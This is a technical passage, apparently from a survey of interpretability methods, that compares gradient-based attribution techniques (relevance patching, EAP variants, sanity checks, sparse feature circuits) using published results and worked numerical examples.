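EAP-GP is better understood as a way of ranking connections than as a more accurate integral. Its path doesn't have to end at the contrasting activation, because each step only brings the outputs closer together. The formula multiplies by the total change in activation instead of by the path's steps, so the scores don't have to add up to the change in the metric. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradients near the end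 of the path.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs only one backward pass but changes the rules for computing it. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a sum of 6 and −2 has a score of 4, its terms get 6 and −2. Each score is an activation times a coefficient. RelP multiplies the difference between the two prompts' activations by this coefficient, where attribution patching uses the gradient.

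For linear layers, the coefficient is the ordinary gradient. The other rules hold part of the computation constant:

- Normalisation divides the residual stream by its scale σ. The rule holds σ constant, as direct logit attribution does, and so ignores how a change in one component rescales all the others.
- An activation function such as GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1. The rule holds Φ(x) constant, which ignores the neuron's switching on or off as x changes.
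- An attention head adds up value vectors using its attention weights. The rule holds the weights constant, which removes every effect that passes through the queries and keys. A component that only changes where a later head attends gets a score of zero.
- A gated MLP block multiplies two branches together. The rule holds half of the product constant, which halves each branch's gradient and so understates the effect of removing either branch, as in GIM.

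Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule in their experiments, so their backward pass goes through the softmax as usual and is still vulnerable to saturated attention. They used the gate rule only for the Qwen2 and Gemma-2 models, because the other models have no gates.

They compared attribution patching and RelP with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with the exact effects for five of their eight models, listing attribution patching first and then RelP.

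| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP's largest gain in correlation was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, the gain was at most 0.03 in five of the eight models, and the correlation fell slightly in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were still only 0.55 to 0.62.

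A few very large errors can destroy a correlation, so attribution patching could still have been useful for some MLP blocks despite its correlation of 0.006. Nanda had already found the linear estimate unreliable for the first MLP block, and it clearly failed there again in GPT-2 Large. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

GPT-2 has no gates, so the improvement on that model comes entirely from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. The activation rule may matter more, since Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 did not make attribution patching much more accurate.

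RelP also does well at finding circuits made up of individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared it with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP was better in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

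### Does an altered gradient still describe the model?

With these rules, the backward pass no longer computes the model's derivative, and even the sign of a score can change. For GELU at x = −1, the true slope is −0.083, while the rule gives Φ(−1) = 0.159.

| Change in x | Real change in output | Gradient estimate | RelP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | +0.016 |
| −1 to 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |

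For the small change, the gradient is nearly right and the rule has the wrong sign, while for the large change the rule is right and the gradient has the wrong sign. The rule is exact for a change to zero because Φ(x) is the slope of the straight line from zero to the function's current value. Neither method is guaranteed to be exact for a change to any other value. Using the true derivative is therefore an advantage only for small changes, and patches are often large.

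The altered gradient is the exact gradient of a different model, which replaces σ, Φ(x) and the other fixed factors with constants. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls this a replacement model. It gives the same output as the original on the prompt in question, but can respond differently to any change. A RelP score describes how the output would change if those factors stayed fixed. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but activation patching measures the change in the original model, where those factors can vary.

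The choice of which factors to hold constant is partly arbitrary. The derivative of x² is 2x, but if a network computes x² as x times x, holding one factor constant gives x. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, RelP therefore violates implementation invariance. A score of zero may also result from the rules alone. When attention weights are held constant, the scores leave out any effect a component has on where a head attends.

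Experiments on the original model are then needed to show whether the scores describe it. The correlations with activation patching provide such evidence, as do the neuron circuits, which the researchers tested on the unaltered network. This evidence doesn't automatically extend to components and tasks that weren't tested. GIM, which uses similar rules, was less accurate than attribution patching for the most important heads in nearly all of Zhang and Wang's tests.

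### Comparing methods on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same models, tasks and contrasting prompts. The benchmark includes the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and the easy and challenge sets of the ARC school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

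For each method, they measure faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and compute two areas:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of f. Higher is better.
- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

A circuit that matches the model at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If f is 2 at every size, the CPR improves to 2 but the CMD worsens to 1. Leaving out components that hurt performance therefore raises the CPR, while a low CMD requires the circuit to behave like the model.

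The table shows CMD for some of the combinations. A dash means that the method was too slow to run.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
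| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average. On CMD, it leads plain EAP only slightly, averaging 0.068 to EAP's 0.075 over all eleven combinations, and EAP would be ahead without the indirect-object result for Qwen. On CPR, EAP-IG beats EAP in all eleven combinations.

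Exact patching did best on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures the effect of removing each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching identified the right connections less well than random scores did. Using too few examples would normally push the result towards chance rather than below it, so the small sample is probably not the full explanation.

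Results also depend on how the scores are used to select a circuit. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, EAP-IG with blended inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single series of circuits can have both, because an area of 3.20 under the curve implies an area of at least 2.20 between the curve and 1. The same scores must therefore have been used to select different circuits, presumably by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Edin and colleagues object to CMD because a method that correctly identifies harmful components adds them early and is penalised for the circuit's low performance.

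A shared task invited other teams to improve on these results. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which connections to remove. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the averaged scores gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. They submitted results for only three combinations of model and task.

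Another team discarded connections whose EAP-IG scores changed sign when they resampled the training examples. This gave some of the lowest CMD scores, including 0.01 on the indirect-object task in Qwen, but on multiple choice in Llama it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) found that the best method depended on the metric. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

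Newer methods learn their scores from many interventions. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares one such method, JuntaLearner, with the Matryoshka attribution of Arora and colleagues on twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution had higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. The average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. JuntaLearner also beat exact patching scores for single components on one summary measure of faithfulness, so even a perfect estimate of each component's separate effect would not have produced the best circuits on that measure.

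Gradient methods can also work without contrasting prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) averages the gradients of the model's weights over paraphrases of each prompt. For each layer's attention heads and MLP block, it finds the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these averages. It then scores each unit by its share of those directions and by how consistent the gradients are across prompts. The method matched or beat EAP and its variants on twelve tasks (not the benchmark's twelve combinations) in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Testing the circuits still required contrasting prompts, because the researchers measured how quickly performance changed as they patched the highest-ranked units.

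## What do sanity checks show about these methods?

A sanity check replaces the trained model with one that has learned nothing useful, such as a network with random weights, and tests whether the attribution scores change. A method that gives both models the same scores can't explain what the trained one learned. These checks take less work than benchmarks that compare scores with interventions, which require many runs of the model, but they are easier to pass. Most of the evidence comes from pixel maps for image classifiers. Checks on hidden layers need more care, because randomising only part of a network can leave a hidden layer's activations unchanged.

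### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two tests of this kind. The first replaces learned weights with random ones. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no trained weights were left. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. At each stage, they compared the new map with the one from the trained network. They ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing).

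The second test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it reproduced the shuffled labels for over 95% of its training images, but it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives this network and a properly trained one the same map, the map reveals nothing about how images relate to their labels.

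They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the maps. Maps of pure noise scored close to zero on all four.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. Both maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network.

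These maps also look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The gradient for a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are on everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes and the gradient changes with it, so the map traces outlines even when the filter is random.

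Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the picture, which makes its maps smooth. SSIM compares maps patch by patch, so two smooth maps can score as similar even if they highlight different places.

### Why products keep their shape

After several stages of randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, and the measures that ignore sign remained high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

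To find the cause, Adebayo and colleagues kept an input fixed and multiplied it by random vectors in place of gradients. The structure of the input dominated the products, especially if most of its entries were zero. Take six activations (0, 0, 0, 4, 1, 0) and two unrelated sets of random gradients:

| | Gradients | Products |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8, −0.6, 1.1 | 0, 0, 0, 3.2, −0.6, 0 |
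| Second set | −0.9, 0.4, 1.0, −0.7, −0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, −2.8, −0.5, 0 |

The units rank in the same order by absolute value in both sets of products, but the unit with the highest signed score in the first set has the lowest in the second.

One can calculate how strong this effect is. Suppose a fraction p of a layer's units are active, all equally strongly, and multiply the activations by two independent sets of random gradients, with positive and negative values equally likely. In a large layer, the rank correlation between the absolute products is about

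3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²)

This rank correlation is 0.996 when 10% of the units are active and 0.86 when half are. It reaches zero only if every unit is active, because it comes entirely from the inactive units, which are tied at the bottom of both rankings. The signed correlation averages zero for every p. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference between the two correlations, but here it arises without any model.

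Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation by running integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without multiplying by x − x′. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from about the third stage of randomisation, and their SSIM with the original was roughly half as high. The signed rank correlation was near zero in both versions.

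The products do depend on the model, since in the linear case they are exact contributions whether the weights are random or trained. A unit with an activation of zero contributes nothing in either network, so two perfectly accurate sets of scores can have an absolute rank correlation of 0.996. The networks differ in the sign and size of each active unit's contribution, so a fair test has to keep the signs. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in reply to the original experiments that integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the signs are kept.

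### The same test at a hidden layer

Cascading randomisation starts at the output. Until it reaches the hidden layer under study, every activation in that layer keeps its trained value, and only the gradient changes. Gradient times activation will then tend to give the same neurons the highest absolute scores, because inactive neurons score zero. A stable list of top neurons doesn't show on its own that the scores are robust, or that they are meaningless, because the layers below fixed much of the list.

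Randomising the layers below instead has the opposite problem, because it changes the activations and therefore their products with the gradient, even if the gradient adds nothing useful. To test whether the gradient adds information, one can multiply the real activations by many random gradients and check whether the real scores stand out from these products.

Attribution patching multiplies each entry of the activation difference δ by the matching gradient entry and sums the products. The sum hides any pattern within δ, but it still depends on δ's length. If the entries of a random gradient are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average absolute score is about 0.8 · s · ‖δ‖. An attention head whose output changes ten times as much between the prompts therefore gets ten times the absolute score on average, even if the layers above it are random.

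For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested both versions of integrated gradients on BERT, a language model that they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They added up the scores within each token's embedding. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero for both versions. They think that positive and negative products largely cancel in the sum. But cosine similarity depends on signs, so the same tokens may still have had the largest absolute scores.

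Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, analysed how large activations pass through random layers. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups of activations, and each activation in the first group is at least K times as large as any in the second. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most

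1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n₁/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the large and small groups. (Binder and colleagues state this as the exact probability, but their proof gives an upper bound.) For K = 10 and groups of equal size, the bound is 3%. With nine small activations for every large one, it is 9%. Large activations therefore usually dominate the neuron's output, whatever the random weights are.

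The theorem covers one neuron, but their experiments suggest that the pattern holds for whole networks. They randomised VGG16 above its twelfth layer and explained its output with layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and left out grass and the surface of a lake. The unrandomised layers had hardly responded to the grass or the lake, so neither could have much effect on the layers above, whether trained or random.

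### Is a bigger change better?

Researchers have used these tests to rank methods, on the assumption that the best method is the one whose scores change most. Binder and colleagues show that pure noise would win such a ranking. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, which makes this factor very small. As long as the covariance isn't negative, no informative map can do better. The same is true of rank correlation and of a normalised squared distance. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which by itself would help the plain gradient to pass.

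Occlusion ranks the methods in the opposite order from randomisation. Using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation found regions with more influence on the class probability than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, since the blurred pictures are unusual and the result depends on how the pictures are altered. But it measures the response of the trained model, whereas randomisation produces a model with no practical use.

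Even exact interventions can look insensitive to a model's weights. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised the last layer of a network and compared the rankings of features before and after. The rank correlation was 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients, and 0.49 for leave-one-out, which removes each feature in turn and measures the change in the output. If a lower correlation meant a better method, the gradient would be better than leave-one-out, the intervention it approximates.

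Some of this stability is correct, because the randomised model still computes part of what the original did. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. A skip connection carries activations around that layer, so the output is approximately the sum of a part that depends on the random weights and a part that doesn't. An accurate explanation has to keep the second part. A transformer's residual stream also carries activations around each attention head and MLP block, so we shouldn't expect randomising one of them to change every score.

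Binder and colleagues suggest measuring the change only for features to which the lower layers respond, and subtracting whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that both refinements are hard to define in general, and that the second ties the test to one architecture. They also suggest that randomising from the bottom up may be more meaningful, because it removes the large activations. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) extends both original tests to methods that report how uncertain a score is. This uncertainty is expected to rise as the weights become random. The extension gives the tests another use but doesn't solve the problem with noise.

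### Does the task decide the result?

An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Similar maps would then be correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in causal terms in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which pictures the researcher tests, so a comparison on one task can't separate the effects of the model and the task.

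They built tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one:

- In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- In another, they drew a rectangle or a circle next to a digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape.
- In a third, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

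Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps differed between the trained and random networks, and they highlighted the digit, the shape or the espresso depending on what the network had learned to recognise.

This evidence consists of example pictures and covers only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. It still refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, because one counterexample is enough. But the method still fails on the bone X-rays, where it produced the same map for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods, because both methods they tested pass on suitable tasks. Their experiments are more informative than the original test because they know which object each network needs and can check whether the map highlights it.

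### Failing and passing

If a method gives identical scores to two models that compute different functions, its scores can't explain the difference between them. This conclusion holds only if the scores, including their signs, are identical or nearly so, and the units' effects differ between the models. A high absolute correlation at a hidden layer doesn't establish that the scores match, because it ignores sign. If the models differ only in one random layer of a ResNet, the units' effects may not differ.

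Passing a sanity check shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way, which would still be true if every score had the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed even though its averaging can give credit to parts of a picture that don't affect the output. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the scores, not to compare methods that both pass. Adebayo and colleagues likewise present their checks as something to run before using a method, not as a judgment of its quality.

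At a hidden layer, one could make the test stricter by repeating the ablations on the randomised network. If randomising the layers above reduces a neuron's ablation effect from 2 to 0.1, its score should fall by about as much. If the effect stays at 2, the score should not change either. Because the test would then check for the correct size of change, random scores would no longer do best.

### Different gradients, same predictions

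Two models can also make identical predictions and have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive this from the softmax. If we add the same quantity t to every logit, each exponential in the softmax is multiplied by eᵗ, which cancels in the division:

e^(z꜀ + t) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ + t) = e^(z꜀) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ)

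Let t be any function of the input or of a hidden activation. Adding t to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but it changes the gradient of every logit by the gradient of t.

For example, let two logits be z₁ = 2a and z₂ = a, where a is a hidden activation. The gradient of the first logit is 2. Adding t = −10a to both gives −8a and −9a, and the gradient of the first logit becomes −8. This shift leaves the probabilities unchanged for every value of a. But gradient times activation now makes a look like strong evidence against the first class, even though raising a makes that class more likely.

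In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19 by adding up the activations in the top left corner of all the final feature maps, multiplying the sum by 10, and adding the result to every logit. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer then highlighted the top left corner whether the picture showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so someone could tamper with a published model this way without affecting them. Further training wouldn't undo the change, because the loss depends only on those probabilities.

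The fault lies in the metric and not in the linear approximation. In the altered network, the logit really does depend on the corner, so patching the corner and rerunning the network would also show a large effect. A single logit is simply the wrong number to explain if the question concerns the model's prediction. Three other metrics are safe from a shared shift:

- The difference between two logits, because t cancels. In the example, it is a both before and after the change.
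- A logit minus the average of all logits, for the same reason.
- The probability or its logarithm, although their gradients shrink when the model is nearly certain.

When Lerma and Lucas computed Grad-CAM from the probabilities, the maps for the original and altered networks were the same. A component can raise the logits of all tokens equally without changing the prediction. This also leaves the logit difference, the usual metric on the indirect-object task, unchanged, but it changes direct logit attribution for a single token.

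Srinivas and Fleuret add that the gradient of the loss can also be unstable, even if the loss hardly changes. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000a) to a metric changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The error here comes from the linear approximation, since the added term could make a gradient score for a completely wrong but would change the measured effect of actually patching a by no more than 0.002.

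Ordinary training doesn't rule out such gradients, so it is puzzling that real classifiers' gradients usually highlight sensible parts of a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. The gradient maps became more structured and more useful when they trained networks to make this model fit the data better, and deteriorated when they made the fit worse. If they are right, a clear gradient map may show what the network has learned about how dogs look in pictures, but not how it tells dogs from cats.

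### When scores are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for all methods that are complete and linear. These include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different sets of other features. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

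Someone who knows a feature's score may want to predict how the model behaves when that feature changes slightly, such as whether raising it raises or lowers the output. The theorem states that no rule based on the score can do this reliably for all models. In the worst case, any such rule's rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms, so it does no better than random guessing.

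The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose there is one feature, with a value of 1 and a reference of 0, and compare two models:

- Model A is m = x, so its slope at 1 is +1.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, and then falls with a slope of −1, which brings it to 1 at x = 1.

The outputs of models A and B both go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But a small increase in x from the input raises A's output and lowers B's. Changing a model's output at the reference can produce any score, regardless of how the model behaves near the input.

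The theorem assumes that the reference, or at least part of it if it is a distribution, lies outside the range of small changes. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions like B, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. In the theorem's setting, the person sees only the score and can't run the model. The result concerns the worst model in the class, so it doesn't show that scores mislead for most trained networks.

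Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't limited to contrived cases. For the simple models m = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable reference, the score and the slope at x = 1 have different signs 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and tried to predict the effect from the scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

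If the change is small enough, the gradient is guaranteed to distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that barely does. Running the model many times can also distinguish them. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

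The theorem applies to a hidden layer if we treat the layers above it as the model and the activations as its features. It then covers both integration along a straight line in activation space and conductance. Conductance qualifies because it is complete and, when those upper layers only add up separate functions of each unit, it gives each unit the change in its own function. So a researcher who wants to steer a model by slightly raising a neuron's activation can't rely on either score to predict whether the output will rise or fall.

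The theorem doesn't rule out using the score to predict the effect of replacing the activation with its reference value. In the example, the effect and the score are both 1 for each model. The two models differ in their sensitivity to x, which a share doesn't measure. Attribution patching isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It has the gradient's guarantee for small changes, but patches are often too large for that guarantee to help.

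*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, as the paper defines those terms. There is also a version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The core of the proof needs only the fact that equally good models can rely on the features to different degrees, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next. This is a reason not to expect the ranking of redundant units in a hidden layer to stay the same when a model is retrained.

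### Random transformers

Researchers have also used random networks to test interpretability methods for language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared five versions:

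- The trained model.
- The model with all weights random, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A control that used the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it strongly. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. Accurate judgments are supposed to show that the feature has a clear meaning.

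For many models and layers, features from the random networks did about as well as features from the trained one. Only the control was close to chance. The autoencoders also often reconstructed activations from the random and trained networks with similar accuracy. The trained model had a clearer advantage among the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers and on models trained on chess games also found clear differences between trained and random networks.

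These results suggest that the structure comes from the text. Each token occurs only occasionally, so a vector that represents tokens is already a combination of a few items from a long list. If the input is x = Dz, where z has few active entries, multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same few active entries in new directions. An autoencoder can find those directions, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. The control removes this structure by no longer giving each token a consistent vector.

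Heap and colleagues could, however, distinguish the trained model from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low, because most features responded to one token or a few. They argue that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't prove that autoencoders find anything of value in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing. Later work, including *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has continued to compare autoencoders with random baselines.

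These experiments tested descriptions of features, not attribution scores, but they affect how to interpret both. Even if a feature has a high attribution score and a clear description, the description may reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

A random transformer is less useful as a control for circuits. Faithfulness is measured relative to the gap in the model's performance between the original and contrasting prompts, and that gap is close to zero in a random model. A better control keeps the trained model and replaces the attribution scores with random ones, as Mueller and colleagues did in their benchmark. If a circuit chosen with random scores is just as faithful as one chosen with attribution scores, the attribution scores did not improve the choice.

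## Does crediting learned features avoid the problem?

Even a perfectly accurate score for a neuron can be hard to interpret, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore also score directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Directions can be easier to understand than neurons, but the metric is just as nonlinear, and finding the directions can introduce new errors.

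### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To test whether a classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes, a researcher collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, records one layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of the metric to the concept is the gradient along that vector:

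sensitivity = ∇m · v

The method reports the fraction of zebra pictures for which this number is positive, and repeats the procedure with other random pictures to check that the result isn't due to chance.

This sensitivity is saliency measured along a direction, with the sign kept, and it shares saliency's weaknesses. Sensitivity to stripes can be high for a picture that contains none. The method also counts only the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes. If 90 zebra pictures have a sensitivity of 0.001 and ten have −5, the score is 0.9 because 90% of the sensitivities are positive.

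Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that methods of this kind also need examples that isolate the concept, so they can test for a suspected mechanism but are poorly suited to finding one that nobody expected.

### Sparse feature circuits

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples. They rewrite an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

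where each vᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ is that feature's activation (zero for most features), b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries, or 32,768. The error ε still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

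They keep ε as a unit of its own and give it a score. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to fᵢ is vᵢ · ∇m. With primes for the values on the contrasting prompt, the estimated changes in the metric are

score of feature i = (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)(vᵢ · ∇m)

score of the error = (ε′ − ε) · ∇m

These scores, summed over all the features and the error, equal (x′ − x) · ∇m, the attribution patching score of the whole vector. If that score is 4 and the real effect of patching the vector is 1, the scores of the features and the error still add up to 4. The dictionary only divides the estimate among more readable units. Patching a single feature changes the activation less than patching the whole vector, so the estimates of the features' separate effects can still be more accurate.

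Marks and colleagues found that first-order estimates were accurate for most features and errors, but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. They therefore integrated the gradient in ten steps for their circuits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later used relevance patching to get comparably faithful circuits without the extra steps.

Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Ablating a few of the features destroyed the performance. Crowdworkers also rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons.

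The comparison is somewhat biased toward the features. An error term is a whole vector, so a circuit that contains one gets many dimensions but counts them as one unit, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the model. Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upward, because earlier features tend to respond to specific words that don't recur in the test sentences. Their "neurons" include coordinates of the residual stream, which no nonlinear function makes natural units. By contrast, the circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* needed only about 200 neurons, all from MLP blocks, in a much larger model.

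Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand an 86-unit circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past the end of the clause. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance on these sentences lies outside it.

Better evidence comes from using the scores to repair a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained one to tell professors from nurses in biographies where every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then ablated the features in its circuit that a human judged to be about gender. On balanced test data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after further training, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. Accuracy for the worst combination of profession and gender rose from 24.4% to 89.0%. For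 this repair, the scores only had to be accurate enough to include the gender features in the circuit.

### Attribution graphs

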